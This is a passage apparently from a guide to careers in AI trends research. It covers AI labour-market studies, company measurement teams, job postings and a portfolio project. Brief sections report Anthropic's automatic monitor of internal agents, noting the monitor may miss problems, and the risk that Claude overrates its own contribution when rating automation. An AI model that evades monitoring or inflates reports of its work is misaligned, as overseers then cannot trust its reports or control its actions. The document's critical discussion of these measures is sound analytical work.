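Critics offered other explanations at once. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, while holding other features of the jobs constant. The 95% intervals below follow from their standard errors:

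| Feature held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education accounts for about half, and with all three controls the result is consistent with no gap or with one as large as the original. AI could still be a cause. It may be affecting graduate jobs because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education would remove some of its real effect. But the data would also fit a slump in graduate hiring unrelated to AI.

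*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* lists other weaknesses in the evidence. Jobs more and less exposed to AI were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. The authors describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

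### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains the fall in early-career hiring better than AI does. The jobs most exposed to AI tend to be desk jobs that people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may wrongly attribute the effects of remote work to AI. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job adverts from the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how hiring changed in more and less exposed occupations, regions and firms. The fall in early-career workers' share of new hires was more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

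Their simplest evidence is timing. Forked Lightning's newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. AI therefore can't have started the fall. The article also suggests that the two explanations may be connected, because remote work turned junior office jobs into written, self-contained tasks that AI could later take over.

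Another economist, Joshua Mask, studied pay, hours and employment among new workers. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that those in jobs suited to remote work earned less than those in other jobs, while exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect.

The Stanford team had a good reply. It used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. The gap also kept growing until mid-2026 and was concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work alone wouldn't predict. But the studies measure slightly different things, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues count how many young people have jobs, while Lambert and Schindler look at who gets hired. Remote work probably explains the start of the decline better than AI does, but AI may have made it worse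 later.

An adviser could tell a labour minister with some confidence that entry-level hiring has weakened in office jobs and that mass displacement hasn't happened. The right remedy depends on the cause. The University of Warwick's summary recommends changing how hybrid offices work, which would help if junior staff are suffering because nobody trains them over video calls, but wouldn't bring the jobs back if AI is replacing them. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre on which workers exposed to AI would find it easiest to adapt if they lost their jobs. A government can use that work to plan support before economists agree on the cause.

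### How economists reach governments

The Council of Economic Advisers, a small team of White House economists who work for the president, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* in January 2026. The paper is about whether AI could make some countries pull far ahead of the rest, as industrialisation did in the original Great Divergence. Most of the Council's senior economists are academics on leave for a year or two, so they can advise the president without giving up their university posts. But the Council is part of the president's office, and its published work usually supports the administration's policies.

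The Congressional Budget Office serves both parties. It can discuss several futures, as it did in its 2024 report on AI, but Congress needs one baseline against which to measure the cost of a bill. Outside economists advise the office through a standing panel. Groups outside government also try to turn growth estimates into budget figures. In a very preliminary analysis, the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that AI could reduce US deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, about 2% of the more than $20 trillion that the government was expected to borrow over the decade.

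Other advice reaches officials through hearings, conferences and short briefs. In January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented draft findings at the AI in Action Conference, and the World Bank hosts the slides. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) covered the same research in a policy brief on AI and jobs. The Stanford team also updates its main charts every month on a public dashboard, so officials can follow the trends between papers.

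AI companies have recruited academic economists too, as staff and as advisory council members. These economists get access to data that governments lack, and they should disclose their ties to the companies.

### Two careers

After a doctorate at Columbia University, Anton Korinek first became known for research on how flows of foreign money can destabilise economies, and what taxes or controls might prevent it. The subject matters a great deal to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and central banks, and he spent time as a visiting scholar at the IMF and the World Bank. In 2017, he and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz wrote an early paper on how AI could affect incomes and employment. He later became a professor at the University of Virginia, where he founded an initiative on the economics of transformative AI.

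Korinek usually gives officials scenarios instead of one forecast. In the IMF's magazine in December 2023, he described one future in which AI advances much as past technologies did, another in which it can do everything people can within 20 years, and a third in which that happens within five years. He suggested that governments prepare for all three and watch for signs of which is happening. In November 2023, he took part in a Senate forum on AI and the workforce. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that he had joined its economic research team, on leave from the University of Virginia, to study how advanced AI could change the economy.

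Erik Brynjolfsson has studied computers and productivity since the early 1990s, when economists were puzzled that businesses were buying so many computers with so little gain in productivity. He spent most of his career at MIT, then moved to Stanford in 2020. He directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and is a professor at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He also co-chaired the committee that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a National Academies report that Congress requested.

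Brynjolfsson's influence comes partly from obtaining data that others can't get, such as the ADP records and the results of the customer service experiment he ran with two colleagues at a company that was introducing an AI assistant. Acemoglu used that experiment in his calculation, so two economists with very different expectations of AI were relying on the same evidence. Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses decide how to use AI, so he has a financial interest in the technology's adoption.

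Korinek and Brynjolfsson had both built a reputation with policymakers before AI became a political issue, which a young researcher can't do quickly. But both started studying AI when few economists were interested in it, and some questions are still neglected, such as how AI companies divide their research spending.

### What the work requires

Economics is the most formal route into trends research. Anyone who wants to lead a study like *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* or advise a finance ministry in their own name will usually need a doctorate and then published papers. Ministries use these credentials as a sign of quality because they can't check every model themselves. A doctorate takes five or six years in the United States, so someone who started in autumn 2026 would finish in about 2032, after many of the decisions that today's forecasts are meant to inform have been made.

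People can contribute sooner. The US government requires its economists to have at least a degree with enough courses in economics and one in statistics, accounting or calculus, although competition often raises the standard in practice. The Council of Economic Advisers employs recent graduates as research assistants, and university labs hire research assistants to clean data and run regressions. Bharat Chandar, second author on the Stanford study, was a postdoctoral fellow when the 2026 update came out.

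Research organisations are more flexible. Epoch AI's *Edu Roldán* lists nine authors for GATE, including Andrei Potlogea, who teaches economics at the University of Edinburgh, and Roldán, a software engineer. Building such a model requires knowledge of growth theory and computing costs, and the ability to write the simulation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has mostly university-based authors, but Cunningham and Parker Whitfill are at METR, and Phil Trammell divides his time between Stanford and Epoch.

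Publishing in journals is also slower than most trends work. Acemoglu released his paper in 2024 and it appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025, by which time reasoning models had changed what AI could do. Economists therefore circulate working papers, which officials often cite before formal review. Epoch can publish a data insight much faster, but a finance ministry is less likely to change a forecast because of one. The doctorate makes most sense for someone who wants to advise on taxes, jobs or growth for decades, but it is a slow way to reach officials who need an estimate next year of how many models a compute threshold will cover.

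## What do measurement teams inside AI companies do?

Several AI companies employ researchers to analyse customers' conversations with AI, along with other records that no public dataset contains, such as test scores for unreleased models. Some of these researchers study customers and the economy, while others measure how much AI is speeding up the company's own work. Anthropic has published data on its own customers, which the Stanford economists used to study which jobs people hand over to AI.

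| What insiders can see | What they can measure | What outsiders usually rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' conversations | Which tasks people give to AI | Surveys and donated chats |
| Scores of unreleased models | Current progress | Scores at release |
| Training records | Compute and efficiency | Estimates from hardware, cost or test scores |
| Staff work records | How much AI research AI does | Company statements |

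Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers collected donated chats from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and sorted them with the categories that OpenAI and Anthropic use. But people willing to donate their chats may not be typical users.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025. Jack Clark told Axios, for *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), that society needed information about what AI was doing to the world. Anthropic's researchers produce the index in four steps:

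1. They sample conversations. The March 2026 edition used a single week in February, but the researchers now take a small sample every day.
2. Claude answers set questions about each anonymised conversation, such as whether it is for work, coursework or personal use. To protect privacy, the researchers study totals and groups of similar requests and don't read individual chats.
3. Claude matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation.
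4. Claude separates delegation from collaboration. "Automation" means that the user hands over a task with little further input. "Augmentation" means that the user works through it with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something.

If someone pastes in a contract and asks for a translation, Claude would probably label this as work, match it to a translator's task and count it as automation. The index identifies tasks but can't reliably identify jobs, so it could miss that the user is a lawyer. It also can't show whether a human translator lost work as a result.

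In the first edition, augmentation made up 57% of use and automation 43%. The split depends heavily on the product. In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that in its chat and Cowork apps, the median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, its programming tool, the median session had a single human prompt. Automation can therefore rise when customers move from chat to Claude Code, even if their work stays the same.

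Daily sampling has also shown that the older one-week samples can be unrepresentative. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample taken then would have greatly overstated how much people use Claude for tax. Personal use also rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

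Anthropic began surveying users in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 replies to records of how the same people used Claude. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs. People who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, but that may be because enthusiasts delegate more. The sample was also unusual, since only 12% were women and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees.

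### What OpenAI and Microsoft have found

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) is OpenAI's main study of its customers. Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues analysed about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal details and a language model labelled the messages, so the researchers didn't have to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Users asked for information or advice in about half of all messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in the rest.

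Only 4.2% of the messages were about programming, whereas 37.2% of queries to Claude in the first Economic Index matched tasks in computing and mathematics. The categories differ, but much of the gap probably comes from Claude's popularity with programmers. Neither company's customers represent AI users in general, and OpenAI's study left out business accounts, where people do much of their paid work.

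Microsoft also has a substantial research programme. In *Working with AI* (2025), Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot to work activities. They recorded what the user was trying to do separately from what the AI did. For example, someone who asks how to fix a printer is doing technical work, while the AI is teaching. This helps to distinguish tasks that AI performs from tasks it helps people with. The study didn't try to predict which jobs AI would replace, but journalists turned its results into lists of such jobs.

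The companies define work differently, so comparing their figures requires reading their definitions first. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which uses Microsoft's review methods and proprietary data, counts a doctoral student's research as paid work. Anthropic lists academic papers and theses among the typical products of coursework. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's office assistant, has only three labels (work, personal and unclear), so a student's essay has no obvious place.

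The labels can also be wrong. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) prints the instructions a model was given for deciding whether a message was about work. They list "Rewrite this HR complaint" as work and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as not work. Many real messages are harder to classify. Errors matter most for rare uses. If 2% of conversations are about some topic, and the model correctly labels 95% of those and 95% of the rest, it will apply that label to about 6.8% of all conversations, and most of those will be false alarms.

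### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

Usage data shows what people ask for, but not how good the result is. OpenAI tried to measure quality directly with GDPval, a test it released in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, in 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. A task might be to produce a legal brief, an engineering design or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

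In the first results, graders judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of cases. The figure for OpenAI's own GPT-5 was about 40%, and by December 2025 OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2. Each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, but in an actual job, finding out what the client wants can be the hardest part. The test therefore doesn't show that AI could do 71% of these jobs.

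Researchers have to contact customers to learn what happens after a chat ends. In November 2026, Anthropic's economists reported on 66 interviews with people at 58 of its US business customers. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, about two thirds of the companies said AI had led them to hire fewer people than they otherwise would have. Only two said it had eliminated a role and put someone out of work. The economists chose a varied sample rather than a representative one, and companies that pay Anthropic may be more enthusiastic about AI than most.

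### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a set of measures for AI companies in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The best known is the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude does.

The index uses Epoch's six-level automation scale. At level 3, AI collaborates with people and does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

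IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. The company took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation.

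Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work relies on ratings made by the company's own models. If Claude tends to overrate its contribution, the figure is too high. Outsiders can't check it without the work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this problem and the lack of a standard method. Human ratings of a random sample of the tasks would be a useful check.

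The jump from less than 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a small improvement could have raised them all to level 4. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now take none. If nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% of the work would still take as long. In practice, AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead.

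Anthropic also published figures on oversight and safety. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked over 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed problems, and the published figures don't show which. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went to AI research. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

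The company has also studied how AI is changing its workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees were directing worked six times as many hours as the employees did. The share of new technical hires who were junior fell from 27% to 9%, according to *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* in Financial Express. The company's researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply. Engineers chose whether to adopt, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between the two groups, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

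### How can outsiders interpret these figures?

Estimating how much employees' productivity gains speed up AI progress is very hard. Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated that doubling the overall speed of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strongly disputes that estimate. Its author guesses that making staff work about five times as fast would be enough, and also doubts that the fourfold gain was real.

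METR's later review gives some evidence on both points. If Redwood's conversion is right, the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported would have much more than doubled the pace of progress. The pace only about doubled, so they probably overestimated the gain. The comparison is rough because few people had used the newest model for long.

OpenAI has released a more technical measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare how well their models predict text they haven't seen before. The usual score is called log-perplexity:

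log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. By the formula above, the typical probability a model gives to the correct token has risen from about 37% to 40% and then to about 45%. These changes look small compared with the difference in what the models can do.

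In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that in the released scores, GPT-5.2 did about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. So OpenAI's progress between the two seems to have come mostly from reasoning and other training after the main run. Since then, the main run has been producing better models again. Outsiders couldn't have learned this from a public index such as the ECI, which combines both sources of progress.

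The measure doesn't reflect later training, and scores from different companies aren't directly comparable because the companies divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's set of test text is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's method of measurement partly explains the shape of its graph.

### What companies choose to release

A company can publish accurate figures and still mislead people by leaving out other figures. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with the company's internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". Policymakers who relied on the risk report would have thought they had more time than METR's evidence suggested.

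Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public from METR's own report, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

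Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement printed by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would help competitors speed up and so increase the risks that METR was worried about. This is a serious argument for hiding research methods, but a weaker one for hiding overall rates of progress, which give competitors less to copy. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to be careful about what it released.

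The bias could go in either direction. A company may want investors to think its technology is advancing very quickly and regulators to think it is advancing at a manageable pace.

### Tom Cunningham's departure from OpenAI

Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, the month OpenAI published the ChatGPT study he co-wrote. That December, WIRED reported that he had quit because he thought the team was drifting from research into advocacy. In his farewell message, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release work on AI's economic harms. At least one other member of the team had left.

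Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's departure in a memo telling staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle News's summary of the WIRED report. OpenAI told WIRED that it had expanded its economic research under its chief economist, Chatterji, and that the team's analysis was rigorous and useful to the public and policymakers.

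OpenAI's reply doesn't fully answer the complaint. A team can expand and do rigorous work while its managers steer it away from uncomfortable subjects. The economists also report to the executive in charge of the company's political and policy work, which adds to the concern. But the evidence for the complaint is limited, consisting mainly of one man's message and the accounts of anonymous colleagues. The reports describe a general reluctance to publish but don't identify a particular finding that OpenAI suppressed. Cunningham hasn't disowned his earlier work either, and his METR staff page still lists the research on how people use ChatGPT.

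A similar concern had come up a year earlier, when Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for AGI, left the company in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said his reasons included wanting more freedom to publish and more independence. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economic researchers under Chatterji. These events are a reason to be more cautious about what OpenAI's economists haven't studied than about the numbers they have published.

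### Is the inside work still worth doing?

The main argument for working inside a company is that much of this evidence wouldn't otherwise exist. OpenAI researchers helped write "GPTs are GPTs", the 2023 paper that rated how exposed different tasks were to language models. Researchers with no reason to please OpenAI then used those ratings. Acemoglu used them for his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, and the Stanford team used them to sort occupations.

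Companies do sometimes publish results that are unfavorable to them. OpenAI released GDPval although a competitor's model ranked first, and Anthropic reported that it was hiring a smaller share of junior staff. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, by Anthropic's economists, presents an interactive model of the US economy in 2030. In its fastest-growth scenarios, knowledge workers face worse wages and job prospects even though the country is far richer.

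Researchers inside a company may also persuade it to release more data. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its perplexity scores because they would help competitors, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Outside groups such as METR can ask for such data, but only people inside the company can decide to release it.

The counterargument is that good researchers make a company's selective evidence look more trustworthy than it is. How much this matters depends on the project. A study published with its data and methods, like the Economic Index, is useful even to readers who distrust the company, because others can test its conclusions. A single percentage based on private records is much less useful unless an outside body such as METR has also seen the records.

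### Who gets hired, and how do governments use the work?

The teams need economists who can work with very large datasets. Cunningham, for example, has a doctorate from the London School of Economics and has worked as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter. Other social scientists can contribute too. Nathan Wilmers, lead author on Anthropic's employment study, is a sociologist who has taught at MIT's business school. Their colleagues write the questions for the models that label conversations, check the labels against human judgements, run surveys and build systems that protect users' privacy. The teams that measure research progress rely more on engineers who understand how the company trains its models.

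Academics can also take part without leaving their universities. In OpenAI's Economist in Residence programme, economists such as Annie Liang of Northwestern University join part-time to lead their own research. They get access to company data, and having a university job to return to should make it easier for them to object if the company tries to influence the results.

California law requires employers with at least 15 staff to state a pay range in job adverts, so applicants to the San Francisco companies can see the range before they apply. It doesn't have to include shares, which can be a large part of the pay. Shares also give researchers a financial stake in the company whose effects they are measuring.

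Governments get most of these teams' results from public reports and datasets. Anthropic's economists say on their team page that they publish and fund research to help policymakers prepare for changes in the economy. Officials can use the Economic Index to see which occupations' tasks people are giving to Claude, but they need employment records to find out whether workers in those occupations are losing jobs.

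Companies are legally required to report some of the information. Before a company can notify the European Commission about a model above the EU's compute threshold, someone inside has to decide which operations count and calculate the model's training compute. That person relies more on the law and company records than on estimation.

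## What skills does the work need, and how do people enter it?

Economists usually need a doctorate to lead this research, but groups that hire people who aren't economists mostly want proof that they can do the tasks. Epoch AI says it will consider anyone "regardless of background, experience, or credentials". Its December 2025 notice, *Data Scientist (Contract)*, offers part-time work collecting facts from research papers, benchmark leaderboards, satellite images, building permits and company accounts. *Researcher, Consultations*, from October 2025, describes a job answering questions from governments, investors and AI companies, often within a day. Its general notice in late 2026, *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, covers six teams, whose subjects include data centres, the chip supply chain, AI's effects on society and the ECI.

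Other employers want a different mix of skills. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, advertised for analysts in summer 2026, including some to study the most advanced AI systems. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role is for people who can design and run experiments on AI models.

| Employer and post | Main requirements | Pay | Location |
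|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data scientist | Attention to detail, judgement about sources | $30–40 an hour, 10–30 hours a week | Remote |
| Epoch AI, consultations researcher | Estimation, strong coding, research experience in some part of AI development | About $100,000 | Remote |
| Epoch AI, researcher or senior researcher | Fast learning, reasoning under uncertainty, clear writing | $115,000–185,000, or $168,000–300,000 if senior | Remote |
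| CSET, research analyst | Relevant degree, two years' experience, one statistical programming language | $72,000–80,000 | Washington, partly from home |
| METR, researcher | Machine-learning research skills, an eye for subtle flaws in methods | $250,000–450,000 | Berkeley, 3–5 days a week in the office |

METR's lowest salary is more than three times CSET's highest, probably because METR competes with AI companies for the same researchers. But CSET's analysts help brief policymakers from their first year, which prepares them better for advising. CSET won't sponsor visas, METR probably can, and Epoch hires in many countries.

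### What do the tasks involve?

An Epoch researcher who wants to know how many chips a data centre holds may have only a permit and some satellite photographs. If the permit allows 100 megawatts and an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the server and cooling, the building could hold roughly 71,000 of them. Newer chips that draw twice as much power would halve that number, and a half-empty building would halve it again. The allowance for cooling changes it by only about 8%. A good estimator therefore looks for evidence about the type of chip and the state of construction before refining the cooling figure.

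Building a dataset takes time and patience. The same model may appear under two names, or a developer's own test score may sit in the same column as an independent tester's. A spreadsheet may turn a missing parameter count into a zero. The researcher has to fix these problems and record a source for every entry so a colleague can check it. Larger datasets also need some programming. In a 2025 job notice for a data analyst, CSET asked for experience with Python and SQL (a language for retrieving information from databases) and a public sample of the applicant's code.

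Reading machine-learning papers mostly means finding a few important details and noticing when they are missing. For example, a developer may report using a dataset of two trillion tokens and mention in an appendix that the model went through it three times. Training compute should then be calculated from six trillion tokens, and a reader who missed the appendix would underestimate it by a factor of three. Researchers also have to judge whether a company's claims are credible. In its consultations notice, Epoch gives the example of a laboratory that reports a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A careful reader would ask who marked the answers and how many attempts the model had.

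Researchers can fit a line to data in minutes but may need days to work out how far to trust it. In the June 2026 version of its *Researcher / Senior Researcher* notice, Epoch AI asked data researchers for experience with bootstrapping. In this method, a computer draws a new dataset at random from the original, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and refits the line. It repeats this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results give a 95% confidence interval.

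Simple bootstrapping treats every model as independent evidence, which is often wrong. If ten of 40 models come from one company, they share methods and data, so they provide less evidence about the field than ten models from ten companies. For its *Senior Researcher, Data Insights* role, Epoch AI asks for people who know when to use hierarchical modelling, which deals with this problem. A hierarchical model can estimate a separate growth rate for each company while pulling rates based on little data towards the average.

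The same senior researcher has to present the result as a short finding around one chart. This is hard because, after weeks of work, it is tempting to include everything. The researcher has to choose the result a busy reader needs and state it in a sentence that remains true when quoted alone. CSET tests for this skill by asking every applicant for a writing sample of at least two pages.

### How are AI tools changing junior work?

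Epoch AI's recent notices suggest that AI is taking over some of the coding. Epoch asked for strong coding skills in its consultations notice of October 2025 and its general notice of June 2026. By November 2026, it had removed them from the general notice's list of skills that every team values. In *Researcher, Evaluations*, a notice from mid-2026, Epoch asks for someone comfortable delegating tasks to AI agents, doesn't require strong software engineering experience, and offers unlimited spending on AI tools.

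One employer's wording is weak evidence. Some coding skill is still useful even where AI writes most of the code, because someone who can't read a script can't tell whether the AI has silently dropped half the data. For one of its research posts, METR required applicants to be able to at least write a quick data-analysis script in Python to answer an important question.

The traditional first job, copying details from papers into a table, looks less secure. OpenAI's agents can already finish nearly half of its shorter research assignments, and juniors make up a smaller share of Anthropic's new technical hires than before. Epoch AI listed no junior data roles on its careers page in late November, though it may have filled the ones it had. Demand for more experienced people seems healthy, as Epoch raised the salary range for its researchers by about 15% between June and November.

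Junior analysts will probably spend more of their time checking data that AI agents collect. If an agent fills in six facts about each of 40 models and gets 3% of the entries wrong, the table will contain about seven errors, and an analyst who rechecks a random tenth of the entries has almost an even chance of finding none of them. A better approach is to start with the entries that most affect the result, such as those for the newest models or for points far from the trend line. But people learn which sources to trust partly by collecting data themselves, so a beginner who delegates all of it may never become good at checking.

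### What carries over to advising?

The consultations job is already close to advising. Within a few days of an important model's release, Epoch's researchers brief clients on whether it is ahead of the trend. Someone who can do that can also help a minister respond to the same news.

Rough estimates are useful in any office because they show which disagreements matter. If officials are arguing about whether a model took 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, an adviser can point out that both figures are above the EU's threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk applies either way. Experience of stating uncertainty also helps, although advisers express it differently from researchers. A researcher might write that open models lag closed ones by seven months, with an interval of four to twelve, while an adviser would tell the minister to plan for seven months but have something ready in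 four.

Other skills are hard to learn outside government, such as knowing what the office you advise has the power to do. For example, a member of the European Parliament might want a higher compute threshold, but only the Commission can adopt the delegated act that would raise it. A draft question asking the Commission when it will finish its review is therefore more useful to that member than a note recommending 10^26 FLOP.

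Timing matters too, because even an excellent estimate can't help a committee that has already voted. Drafting a law requires a kind of precision that a research paper doesn't. "Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP" is clear enough for a chart, but a bill has to specify whether later fine-tuning counts and who does the calculation. Discretion may be the biggest adjustment for people from open research groups, who are used to publishing their data. An adviser may not even be able to tell a former colleague what question the minister asked.

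Some fellowships teach some of these skills. Horizon, which places people with technical knowledge in US policy jobs, trains its fellows part-time from January to March. The training covers how the federal government works and how to write memos (Opportunity Desk, 2026). After that, fellows learn mainly on the job. The host organisation directs their work (Horizon, 2026), so a fellow who wants to study compute trends may have to work on something else.

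### A portfolio project

For a senior research post, METR asked applicants for public research, writing, code or something else that showed careful thinking. A small, finished project can show this, and employers sometimes publish questions they want answered. Epoch AI's *(Senior) Researcher*, from early 2026, suggests estimating how quickly the cost of running AI falls, or studying how open models (which anyone can download) catch up with the best closed ones.

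The question about open models is a good choice because it matters to governments. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The lag is therefore roughly the time a government has to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. The project could go as follows:

1. Narrow the question (8 hours). Find out what Epoch and others have already published, and choose something they haven't covered. One version is: "When a closed model reaches a given ECI score, how many months pass before an open model matches it, and has this changed since 2023?" Write down a guess before looking at the data.
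2. Gather about 40 models, half of them open (20 hours). Record each one's developer, release date and ECI score, with the score's interval and a source. Collect at least the first ten by hand.
3. Calculate the lag (8 hours). For each closed model, find the first open one with at least the same score and count the months between them. If no open model has matched a closed one after ten months, its lag is "at least ten months". Leaving it out would make the typical lag look too short. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can handle these cases.
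4. Try to break the result (14 hours). Leave out one developer at a time, start in 2024 instead of 2023, and replace the ECI with a single benchmark. Then estimate the lag another way. If open models are 8 points behind and the best closed models gain 15 points a year, the lag is 8/15 of a year, or just over six months. Report all the answers, including the awkward ones.
5. Publish the data, the code, one chart and a one-page policy note (20 hours). Address the note to a particular office, such as the team that prepares for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Give the lag with its range, explain which decision it affects, and say what would change the estimate.

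The total is 70 hours, or seven weeks at ten hours a week. A first attempt could take twice as long, because cleaning the data nearly always takes longer than expected. The note should also include a warning that some developers tune their models to popular benchmarks. If developers of open models do this more than others, the real lag is longer than the calculated one.

An analysis can be useful even if its result isn't surprising. ErnestScribbler's check of METR's time horizons, for example, mostly confirmed the growth rate. Anyone with the published data could have done it, without working in the field or giving their real name.

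### Direct hiring and volunteering

Work tests make it worthwhile for people without impressive CVs to apply directly. METR judges applicants mainly on such tests, usually followed by an in-person trial. Students can apply to be a *Student Research Assistant* at the Forecasting Research Institute, a remote job of about ten hours a week at $20 an hour. Applicants take a one-hour test, then a paid ten-hour test, and have up to three short interviews. The institute also pays full-time data analysts $70,000 to $130,000, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

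Epoch accepts general expressions of interest but doesn't review them regularly, so people who want an answer are better off applying for an advertised job.

Epoch's founders began as volunteers, but their path is a poor guide to how people usually enter the field. They were early to a neglected subject, and people who did similar unpaid work without success are rarely written about. Volunteering also favours those who can afford to work for nothing. Now that Epoch has paid people to collect the same kind of data, an independent project is probably a better use of unpaid time, because the author chooses the question and gets the credit.

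### Fellowships

Fellowships are the best-documented and most crowded route. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington, where fellows do a supervised research project. Kumar was a fellow there, and his forecast of how many models would exceed each compute threshold shows that a fellowship project can be trends research.

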